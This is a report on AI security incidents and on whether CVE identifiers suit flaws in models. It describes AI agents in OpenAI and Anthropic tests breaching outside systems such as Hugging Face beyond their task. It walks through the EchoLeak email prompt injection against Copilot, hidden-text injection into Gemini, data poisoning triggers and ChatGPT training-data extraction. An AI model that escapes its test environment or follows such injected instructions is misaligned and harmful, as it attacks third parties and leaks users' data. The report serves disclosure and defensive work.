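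After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the product harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. This suggests that Codex users face a much smaller risk than the July tests alone imply, but developers who run the model in a different harness may not get the same protection.

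Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not act on several signs that its agents were escaping their test environments. A misconfiguration can't explain that inaction either. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

### Who told the victims, and when

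In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, an outsider finds a fault and tells the vendor, but in these cases the AI company held the evidence and the victim often didn't know about the intrusion. The test transcripts can show how a model got in and what it took, which the victim needs to know to fix the vulnerability, replace its credentials and warn its customers. The AI company therefore has a strong duty to tell the victim, even if its contractor caused the fault and no harm was intended.

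| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | From April | 11–13 July |
| Victim's own detection | None by the two organisations that Anthropic had reached | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| Company found its models' role | 23–24 July | 20 July |
| Company told the victim | 27 July | 20 July |
| Company told the public | 30 July | 21 July |

Both companies acted within days once they knew, but Hugging Face had already told the public. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents within two days, so the delay of about three months was due more to not looking than to the difficulty of the search. A duty to tell victims does little good unless companies also check their own tests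 for such incidents.

The public accounts also vary in detail. OpenAI named Hugging Face and published a long technical report alongside METR's. Anthropic described what each model did but declined to name the victims, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Withholding the names protects the victims from embarrassment and further attacks, but people whose data was in the database must rely on the unnamed company to tell them. Anthropic says it notified PyPI and contacted or tried to contact three organisations. It doesn't say whether it traced the owners of the other 14 systems that ran Mythos 5's code.

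*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The statement did not name the company that Meta's model had breached. Google confirmed the breaches about four months after they happened.

A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. These dates alone don't show whether a testing harness was at fault, but a victim needs prompt notice either way.

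The Hugging Face breach also involved ordinary software vulnerabilities, which OpenAI could report through the usual channel. It told JFrog, the maker of a software service in OpenAI's test environment, about the vulnerabilities that the agents had exploited in that service, and one of these vulnerabilities later received the identifier CVE-2026-66384. The public instead learned about the agents' conduct through blog posts, a conference talk and the two August reports.

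METR has asked companies to log such incidents and to investigate why the model acted as it did in the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations or at least review them. These steps would be voluntary, unlike the reporting that some laws require.

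## Flaws in AI products that received CVE identifiers

The CVE system works well for many AI flaws, including some in which a model's behavior contributes to the damage. In the clearest cases, people can name the product, agree on which security rule it broke, and fix the software around the model.

### EchoLeak: how one email could extract a company's data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, Copilot searches the company's mail, files and chats for relevant material and passes what it finds, along with the question, to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2025). Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may later retrieve that email.

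Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI products, found that an outsider could use such an email to steal company data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the finders' account. The data flowed as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email whose instructions seem to address the human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection lets it through.
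2. The employee later asks Copilot about a subject that the email appears to cover. Copilot retrieves the email and puts it in the model's input, alongside internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out sensitive information and writes it into the web address of an image in its reply. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter misses this one because of the way it is written.
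4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Copilot's web page allows images only from approved addresses, so the attacker's link goes through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.
5. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, and the address it requests contains the stolen data.

The trust boundary in this case is between outside email and the company's internal data, so an email from a stranger should not give its sender access to internal files. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

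Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but the attack still depends on the employee asking Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. Aim made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that seemed to cover many workplace subjects.

The researchers had built two weaker versions first. In one, the employee had to click a link in Copilot's reply. In the other, the data left through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, and the employee had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The model behaved much the same way in all three versions. It followed the email's instructions and wrote a secret into a web address. The browser and the Teams service, which are ordinary parts of the product harness, made the third version more dangerous.

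### From the report to the repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim co-founder Adir Gruss says Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. He considered the five-month total very long for such a flaw. He said it took that long partly because the flaw was so new that finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining it to them took time.

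Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study that relies heavily on Aim's report, says Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's research both appeared on 11 June.

Microsoft has not explained the fix in detail. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and images from external content, and report new options to stop Copilot from using external email in some contexts. Both are changes to the product harness, and neither requires retraining GPT-4.

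### What customers learn from the record

Until recently, a flaw like EchoLeak would probably have received no CVE identifier. Cloud companies used to say nothing about flaws in their services unless customers had to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE identifiers for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers had nothing to install. It cited a CVE Program rule that encourages CNAs to assign an identifier if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if others need to act on it or assess their risk. The commitment covers only critical flaws, so customers may never hear of lesser ones in a hosted assistant.

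GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the EchoLeak record, which lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the product, has a dash in place of a version number and carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Its one-sentence description mentions neither email nor Teams. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) copies, adds that Microsoft has fully mitigated the vulnerability, that users don't need to do anything and that the CVE exists "to provide further transparency".

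Customers can learn from the record that Copilot had a serious flaw and that Microsoft has dealt with it, but not when the exposure began, when Microsoft repaired the flaw, or how to check for a past attack. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, but outsiders can't easily verify this. The employee's browser contacted a Microsoft address, so a company's own network logs would probably show nothing unusual.

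ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, would have been even harder for a customer to see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the research agent sent the stolen data from the provider's side, so the request might never appear in the user's browser or on the customer's monitoring systems.

The severity score is also less certain than it looks. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, which is critical, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high. Both assessments treat the attack as easy, possible over a network, and a serious threat to confidentiality. They differ on two entries:

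- Microsoft recorded a change of "scope", which in CVSS means that a flaw in one component harms something that another component is supposed to protect. The database recorded no change.
- Microsoft recorded a small loss of integrity, and the database recorded none.

Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, the change of scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the loss of integrity raises it to 9.3. Microsoft's value for scope seems better, because Copilot exposed mail and files that other services were supposed to protect.

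Both assessments also list the attack as needing no user interaction. This is debatable, since the employee has to ask Copilot a question. If Microsoft had counted that question as interaction, its score would have been 8.2. CVSS has no separate entry for a victim who works normally while an assistant reads the attacker's text.

Automated tools that use the record can also give misleading results. GCVE's copy includes an EPSS score, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In November 2026, EchoLeak's score was about 7%, higher than the scores of 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the service about 18 months earlier. A security team that sorts its work by this score should first filter out flaws it cannot fix.

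### GitLab: prompt injection with a version to install

GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, the flaw that exposed private discussions, also involved prompt injection. Many organisations run GitLab on their own machines, so their administrators needed the CVE record to find out whether they were exposed. MITRE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) gives the affected range as version 16.0 up to, but not including, the repaired versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator can quickly compare those numbers with the installed version to see whether to update. Copilot's customers had no comparable version range to check and no update to install.

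GitLab's score of 6.4 is well below either score for EchoLeak, mainly because the attack was harder to carry out. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) reproduces a rating that counts a high loss of integrity, although the vulnerability's description mentions only data theft. Without the integrity loss, the CVSS formula gives 4.8. Assessors of both GitLab and Copilot thus had to decide whether an attacker who controls a model's reply has altered anything, and CVSS provides little guidance.

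The two vendors also classified their flaws differently. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) lists GitLab's flaw under CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, whereas Microsoft put EchoLeak under CWE-74, a general class for injection attacks. Anyone who counts prompt injection flaws by searching for CWE-1427 will therefore miss EchoLeak.

### Claude Code: faults in an agent's product harness

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's computer and can execute commands there, so its product harness asks the user to confirm some commands first. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) describes a command-parsing error that let an untrusted command run without that confirmation. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to insert text into the material the model was reading.

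Prompt injection was thus a likely route of attack, but the flaw that received the CVE identifier was in ordinary code. After the repair, a hidden instruction may still cause the model to request a dangerous command, but the harness will then require approval from the user, who can refuse. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) rates the flaw 8.7 (high).

Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 1.0.20. Most users didn't have to do anything because Claude Code updates itself by default. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), an entry in its advisory database, Anthropic also forced versions older than 1.0.24 to update. Automatic updates are almost as convenient as a fix on the vendor's servers, and users can still check which version they have.

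A second Claude Code flaw did not involve the model. A programmer who downloads someone else's project also downloads its settings file. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) explains that this file could make Claude Code send its requests to an attacker's server instead of Anthropic's. Claude Code did so as soon as the programmer opened the project, before asking whether to trust it. The requests could contain the user's API key, a secret code that lets anyone who has it run up charges on the customer's account.

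This leak could have happened with any model, because the key could be sent out before the model read anything. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65, and the CVE record was published on 21 January 2026. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), the report by the researchers at the security company Check Point who found the flaw, came out five weeks later. The delay gave users who update by hand some time to install the new version before the details became public.

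### PyTorch: a model file that runs code

PyTorch is a widely used software library for building and running AI models. Developers often download a model as a file and load it with PyTorch. Besides the weights, some of these files can contain code that runs during loading, so loading a stranger's file can be as dangerous as running a stranger's program. PyTorch has a setting that is supposed to load only the weights, and its documentation described this setting as safe.

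Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reports that Ji'an Zhou showed a malicious file could run code even with the setting turned on. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, which affected version 2.5.1 and all earlier ones. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a score of 9.3, the same as Microsoft's for EchoLeak, but the two scores use different versions of CVSS and describe different harms. EchoLeak exposed data, while the PyTorch flaw could give an attacker control of the computer that loaded the file.

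PyTorch's documentation made the case easy to judge, because the developers had put in writing the security policy that the flaw violated.

### Why the identifiers fit

| Product and identifier | Security rule broken | Affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711 | Outsiders must not read company data | The hosted service, with no version number | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 |
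| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Private discussions stay private | From 16.0 up to the repaired versions | Customers install 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-54795 | The user confirms untrusted commands | Before 1.0.20 | Automatic or manual update |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | No data leaves before the user trusts a project | Before 2.0.65 | Automatic or manual update |
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | The weights-only setting runs no code from the file | 2.5.1 and earlier | Users install 2.6.0 |

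In each case, a reader can tell that the product broke a rule without judging what a good answer from the model would have been. The company's data should not have reached a stranger's server, however helpful or polite Copilot's reply was. A tester can also confirm the fix by repeating the attack and checking whether the data still leaves or the command still runs.

The vendor could repair these flaws without changing the model's weights because the harm passed through software it controlled, but this also limits what the repairs can fix. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would require better models or mandatory controls in the applications. EchoLeak's repair closed one route by which data could leave Copilot, but GPT-4 may still have followed instructions in other emails. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129* describes a later information disclosure flaw in the same product. A CVE identifier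 for the model's tendency to follow such instructions would be much harder to define, since no product update would clearly end it.

### Google's refusal to fix hidden text in Gemini

In 2025 a researcher at the security company FireTail showed that Google's Gemini assistant would follow instructions hidden by ASCII smuggling, which uses characters that a model can read but that don't appear on the screen. An attacker could put such instructions in an email or a calendar invitation and wait for the user to ask Gemini for a summary. According to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*, the hidden text could change the organiser's details or lead the user to a malicious website.

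Google declined to treat the finding as a security vulnerability. It classified the attack as social engineering, which means deceiving a person rather than breaking into a system, and said it didn't plan to fix it. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) notes that this puts the responsibility on the user.

Google's position has some merit. For the malicious link to do harm, the user still has to believe the Gemini summary and visit the website, as with an ordinary fraudulent email. Aim's first version of EchoLeak also needed a click, but its link already contained the company's secrets.

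Another weakness of the comparison with fraudulent email is that a careful reader can examine a suspicious email but can't examine invisible characters, and the false information comes from Google's own assistant. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* concedes that the flaw may not technically be a security bug, but finds the refusal worrying because users can connect Gemini to their Gmail inbox. Google could fix the flaw without waiting for a better model by having its software remove invisible characters before the text reaches Gemini, although an attacker could still try visible instructions.

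Two security researchers had a more general version of this argument in November 2025. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that in about 95% of cases, prompt injection is only a way to deliver an attack, and the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do next, such as load a web address chosen by the attacker. He advises developers to fix what the application allows, because rules in the system prompt help but attackers can usually get around them. Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that prompt injection is itself a vulnerability, and that some vulnerabilities have no patch.

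Thacker's view explains the EchoLeak repair well, since Microsoft could block the route by which the data left, and it gives developers something they can do today. It is less helpful for Gemini, where the summary itself can cause harm and the application can't stop showing summaries without losing the feature. Miessler's view covers that case, and the CVE Program's rules support it, since they don't make a CVE number depend on a fix.

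Google had not changed its position when the press reported the dispute in October 2025. By then FireTail's method was public, and Gemini users had no fix and could not expect one.

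## Should a model itself receive a CVE identifier?

The CVE records for Copilot, GitLab, Claude Code and PyTorch all name an application or a software library, not a model, even where a model followed the attacker's instructions. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post on its developer site, defends this practice. The argument holds for most proposed model CVEs, but it is weaker for a fault that occurs in one model's weights and disappears in the next release.

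### NVIDIA's categories and tests

NVIDIA sorts the proposals for model CVEs into three categories:

- **Faults in the software around the model.** An application may handle user sessions insecurely, or a framework (shared software that loads and runs models) may have a bug. These deserve CVE identifiers in the name of the application or framework.
- **Supply chain problems.** Someone may tamper with the weights, poison the training data or break into the site that hosts the files. NVIDIA would mostly leave these to checks on where files come from and whether anyone has altered them.
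- **Statistical behaviour.** Models memorise data, show bias and make mistakes on inputs designed to fool them. NVIDIA does not count these as vulnerabilities and wants developers to limit the damage through the design of the application.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which a website lets an attacker insert commands into its database queries and extract data one bit at a time. The database answers every query correctly, so the fault lies with the website. NVIDIA argues that a model likewise only computes an output from its input, while the application controls who can send inputs and what happens to the outputs.

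The comparison is imperfect because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream. Developers who use language models therefore can't separate the two as reliably as web developers can separate a visitor's text from the commands in a database query.

The CVE Program makes this distinction in its rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE identifier. If there is no secure way, the CNA must assign a single identifier for all of them. For prompt injection, the outcome therefore depends on whether an application can use the model safely, for example by keeping private data away from it. Often it can, which supports NVIDIA's position. This is less clear for an assistant that has to read strangers' emails and private files together.

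NVIDIA proposes two tests for any model CVE. The failure test is whether the model has failed at its intended function, inference, in a way that violates a security property. The usefulness test is whether the issue is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. An identifier issued only because all models are vulnerable to a known kind of attack would fail the usefulness test. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

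The failure test depends heavily on what a model's "intended function" is. If it is to compute outputs from the weights, a model can hardly ever fail. But a program with a security hole also runs its code exactly as written, and engineers still call it faulty because it does something that its makers promised, or its users reasonably expected, it would not do. The CVE definition allows for this by including violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy". NVIDIA's summary of the definition omits that phrase and mentions only guarantees of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

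### The tests applied to four examples

A model may recite private data it memorised in training, such as a medical letter. NVIDIA says that a model which leaks training data is behaving as expected, and that developers should respond at the system level with measures such as query monitoring or differential privacy. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can affect a result. But developers usually apply it during training, so it changes the model's weights rather than the system around the model.

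The patient has clearly lost confidentiality. Whether the model has failed depends on what the developer promised about personal data and what people could reasonably expect. A CVE record that reported only that the model memorises some text would not be useful, because all large models do. A record that named the releases that reproduce private letters would help customers identify which ones to stop using. But it would also help attackers choose which releases to target, and the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

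NVIDIA holds that in a jailbreak, the model applies its weights as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit a hostile request. The CVE Program's rules are mostly consistent with this view. Under the rules since August 2026, the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. A classifier that a programming error switches off for some customers would meet the second exception. A universal jailbreak might show that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, but the rule does not specify how often a safeguard has to fail.

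The CVE Program's 2024 rules gave a different example of an exception, a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". That wording favoured companies that promised little, while the new wording focuses on the safeguard itself.

Jailbreaks vary in how well they meet the usefulness test. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a CVE record for one model gives its customers little help in choosing an alternative. A CVE identifier could help firms that still use an older release if the jailbreak works on that release but fails on the next.

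**Unsafe loading of a model file** fits NVIDIA's argument best. As in the PyTorch case, the harm happens before the model produces any output, and converting the weights to a safe format removes the risk, so the identifier belongs to the loading software. An attacker's malicious file would not normally get its own identifier, because the rules exclude general-purpose malicious code.

An attacker can poison a model's weights by adding malicious examples to the training data, so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. For example, an image classifier might mislabel any picture that contains a certain mark. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE identifier, because the poisoned weights are a "discrete, trackable artifact". The poisoning violates the model's integrity, and users could use the identifier to find out which file to delete. The CVE Program's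 rules allow, but do not require, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability.

NVIDIA still thinks that checks on data sources and file authenticity often handle poisoning better. But if an attacker poisoned the data before the developer trained the model, the developer itself published the bad file, so the file will pass an authenticity check.

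| Example | Does the model fail in a way that violates a security property? | Would an identifier help users of this model? | What the record should name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised private data | NVIDIA says no; arguably yes if the developer had promised to keep such data out | Yes, if another release does not recite it | The model release |
| Jailbreak | Usually no, under the rule on imperfect detection | Only if it is specific to some releases | The safeguard or service, if it has a specific fault |
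| Unsafe file loading | No, since the model has not run yet | Yes, but as users of the loading software | The loading software |
| Poisoned weights | Yes | Yes | The weight file |

Neither test depends on intent. If an accident in training gave one release the same hidden trigger, the model would violate integrity in the same way, and users would still need to know which file to delete. NVIDIA's reasons for its exception therefore apply to any reproducible fault specific to one set of weights, and deliberate poisoning is the clearest example.

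### The case for numbering models

Developers release model weights as versioned files, like other software, and NVIDIA itself calls models "software artifacts". Anyone can compute a file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. A CVE record has to identify an affected product by details such as its supplier, name, version or date, and a model release has all of these.

A practical difficulty is that people publish altered copies of open models, retrained for new tasks or compressed to run on smaller computers, and a fault in the original may or may not survive these changes. The CVE Program's format lets a record list a product as "unknown", even permanently, if someone suspects that it is affected but nobody has investigated. A record listing hundreds of copies as unknown would be correct but not very helpful.

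Developers can also repair weights by training the model further. NVIDIA says that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the rules, a vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix exists. Deciding when retraining has worked is harder. Suppose it cuts the success rate of an attack from 20% to 0.1% per attempt. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If a fix is incomplete, the rules allow a CNA to treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with a new number, or to keep using the old one.

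Retraining also makes it hard to count vulnerabilities. Under the rules, a CNA assigns separate CVE identifiers to faults that a supplier can fix independently. One round of training may remove several bad behaviours, and nobody may know in advance which ones. A CNA that is unsure should assign a single identifier. A thousand prompts that exploit the same tendency would therefore not each need their own.

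Many people use a model only through a provider's servers, but a vulnerability in a hosted service can receive a CVE identifier, as EchoLeak did. A firm that has built its product on someone else's model may need an identifier to assess its own risk. The CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers for products that were never public, so the unreleased models that attacked outside companies in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests would not normally qualify.

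The strongest practical reply is that defenders need a common name for a flaw. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller says that without one, reports end up scattered across blogs, code repositories and company advisories, and suppliers use different labels for the same issue. Security teams then struggle to recognise duplicates, and their scanning tools have no common identifier to search for. Keller's examples include seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might use to obtain personal data. He says that such issues typically get no CVE identifier because they concern the system's behaviour rather than a defect that a patch can remove. The problem he describes is real, although his employer, Zafran, sells vulnerability management software and so has an interest in better identifiers.

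Under the programme's rules, a CNA that has made a good-faith effort and still cannot decide should assign the number, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security similarly called CVE a naming system at a forum on 30 July 2026. Ray Carney of Tenable said there that a record does not show an organisation what to fix first.

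NVIDIA argues that CVEs for models would add noise without giving anyone an action to take. The forum's participants gave this concern some support. Some said the number of vulnerability reports they receive had grown tenfold or more, and many described backlogs in checking reports and publishing records. Those backlogs would grow if every jailbreak prompt could become a CVE request.

Names for general classes of weakness can reduce this conflict. Prompt injection already has a class, CWE-1427, so it does not need a CVE identifier for every model. A CVE identifier is useful when a particular release has a fault that other releases lack. This follows from NVIDIA's usefulness test, which is better than the failure test. As NVIDIA interprets it, the failure test excludes nearly everything a model does before anyone considers whether users were harmed.

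### What the CVE Program has done

Keller reports that a CVE working group on AI formed in August 2024. Its early view on prompt injection falls between the two sides. A case can receive a CVE identifier if it leads to a familiar security weakness, such as the exposure of personal data, but generally should not if it only gets past a detector. A related group is drafting new weakness classes for AI, which CVE records could then cite.

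Official guidance has been slow to appear. In January 2025 the group was already drafting a document on when AI flaws should get identifiers, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which approves the programme's rules. Board members agreed on a blog post about the group's findings and wanted to explain the reasoning early, so that the formal guidance would not surprise people.

On 1 October the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, according to the CVE Board's minutes (2025). The draft covers prompt injection and flaws in how model files are loaded, among other issues, and aims to clarify when such flaws should receive CVE identifiers. The group stressed that most issues come from applications rather than the models they use. This is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions. The Board was still discussing whether to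 publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members also supported adding case studies to the CVE website.

It is unclear whether a final version of the playbook has appeared. The CVE Program's notes on the July 2026 forum, which dealt with the many bugs that AI tools now find in ordinary software, do not mention it. The program's rules of August 2026 have no section on models, but they forbid a CNA to decide a case solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example. A CNA therefore cannot turn down a request just because the product is a model, but it could argue, for instance, that the behaviour has no security impact.

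### AI companies as numbering authorities

AI companies have begun to take part in these decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called for AI companies to be more closely involved. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), which gives its scope as vulnerabilities in "software, services, and open-source projects they develop, maintain, or distribute".

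This is a news site's account, so anyone preparing a request should check the authoritative wording in the CVE Program's public list of partners, where every approved scope has to appear. As Callahan words it, the scope clearly covers Claude Code but does not mention models. A model that customers reach through Anthropic's servers is arguably part of a "service", and weights are arguably "software", but a CNA could read either word more narrowly.

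If the scope does cover models, Anthropic gets to decide first whether a flaw in Claude is a vulnerability. That gives the company some power over its own record, and it may prefer not to have critical CVEs against its main product. Under the CVE Program's rules, when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. If Anthropic assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw in Claude's weights, it could also set a useful precedent for other CNAs.

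The August 2026 rules now require a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict the steps needed to assign and publish it. If a company accepts requests only under a strict confidentiality agreement, it gives up its first chance to decide whether to assign an identifier, and an outside researcher can ask another CNA.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies that use their models to find bugs in other people's software. It does not settle whether a flaw in a model should receive a CVE identifier.

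### How many CVE records concern AI

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, Maugeri (2025) tried to count the AI-related records among about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. That was too many for one person to read, so he built a system of AI agents in which one part proposed a label and another criticised it. The labels were "Non-AI"; "AI Supply Chain", for traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on; and "Adversarial AI", for attacks aimed at the AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial records to a NIST list of attack types.

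| Label | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two thirds of the AI-related records thus concern ordinary faults in the surrounding software. Maugeri also found that disclosures with adversarial implications had increased since 2024, and that some of NIST's attack types were still underrepresented.

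Even a small rate of labelling errors could distort the counts because AI-related records are rare. If the system mislabelled 0.5% of the roughly 126,000 other records as adversarial, it would produce about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole category contains. Maugeri recommends using the full text of advisories as well as the CVE records, which should help because many CVE descriptions are only a sentence or two long.

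The study gives limited support to NVIDIA's claim that the real vulnerabilities are in frameworks and applications, because a count of CVE records includes only flaws that received a number. If CNAs turn down flaws in models, or researchers don't request identifiers for them, the records will contain few such flaws however many exist. Even the adversarial records need not name a model as the affected product. GitLab's prompt injection flaw, for example, is recorded as a flaw in GitLab.

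### What a careful CVE claim states

A CVE identifier shows that a CNA judged something to be a vulnerability. The flaw may still be minor, since a CNA in doubt should assign the number anyway. Others may also disagree with the judgment, and a published record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. Anyone who announces a flaw before the record exists should say whether a CNA has assigned a number, refused one or not yet answered.

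For a flaw that may lie in a model, the claim should also state:

- **The component.** This may be the weights, a classifier, the provider's interface or the product harness. A reporter who has not tried the same weights in another harness should say that the component is still uncertain.
- **The version.** For published weights, this means the release and ideally the checksum. For a hosted model, it means the exact model name and the dates of the tests.
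- **The violated property.** The claim should say whose data leaked, what an attacker could alter or which documented rule the system broke. "The model behaved badly" is not enough.
- **The reproduction rate.** This is the number of successes and the number of attempts, along with the settings and the way the reporter judged success.
- **The available repair.** This may be a new release, a change on the provider's servers or a restriction that customers can apply themselves. If there is none, the claim should say so.

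A careful claim about an invented model might read: "In tests from 3 to 5 March, the published weights of Model M, release 2.1, reproduced a patient's private letter in 12 of 200 attempts at default settings, with no files or tools attached. We compared each output with the original letter. According to the developer's documentation, the training data contains no medical records. Release 2.2 did not reproduce the letter in 600 attempts at the same settings, so its rate is probably below 0.5%. Customers who cannot switch releases can block the passage with an output filter. We requested a CVE identifier on 9 March and have not received a reply."

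## Two research disclosures to model providers in 2023 and 2024

Model M and its patient letter are invented, but researchers reported the same kind of leak in ChatGPT in 2023. A few months later, a team with many of the same members reported that outsiders could calculate part of a model from what its programming interface returned. Both teams used coordinated disclosure with a 90-day embargo. Providers responded to both reports by restricting what users could send. The restrictions made the second leak much more expensive to exploit but did not fix the cause of the first.

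### Training data from ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT could be made to recite its training data. The tests available at the time were misleading because they suggested that it hardly ever did so. An odd, repetitive kind of request made the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce text like the web pages it was trained on. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from the training data, and such copies appeared about 150 times as often as in normal use. For about $200 in fees, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different passages of training data, some with the contact details of private individuals.

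OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team needed another way to tell memorised text from invented text. They combined four public collections of web text, totalling nine terabytes, and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row matched exactly. They chose 50 because accidental matches in a check on recent news articles had never run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length. The method probably missed many memorised passages. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, while the collections contained only 70.

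Their estimate that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte is much less certain, because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at a rate similar to a smaller open model's.

The team also found good evidence that the fault was in the weights. They prompted ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages it had recited. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model with different later training, completed 75%. The two models have different weights, so this is not a strict test of one model in two harnesses. But they would hardly reproduce the same passages unless both had memorised them in an earlier, shared stage of training. The later chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text, which explains why ordinary tests missed it.

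### What OpenAI changed, and what it left

The researchers give the dates in a companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. Nasr noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023, and on 31 July the team realised that the output was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models in the study, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. The ChatGPT-specific attack had not worked on any other production model they tried.

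The researchers withheld little from the published paper, which contains the method, a complete transcript and the 100 longest passages. By then OpenAI was blocking the kind of prompt they had used, and a reporter who tried the attack got a refusal, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The fix may not have reached every copy of the model. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* says its reporter could still trigger the behaviour through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

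The companion post distinguishes a vulnerability from an exploit, which is one way of using the vulnerability. In these terms, OpenAI had blocked an exploit. The vulnerability, which no prompt filter removes, was that the model had memorised its training data and could be made to reproduce it.

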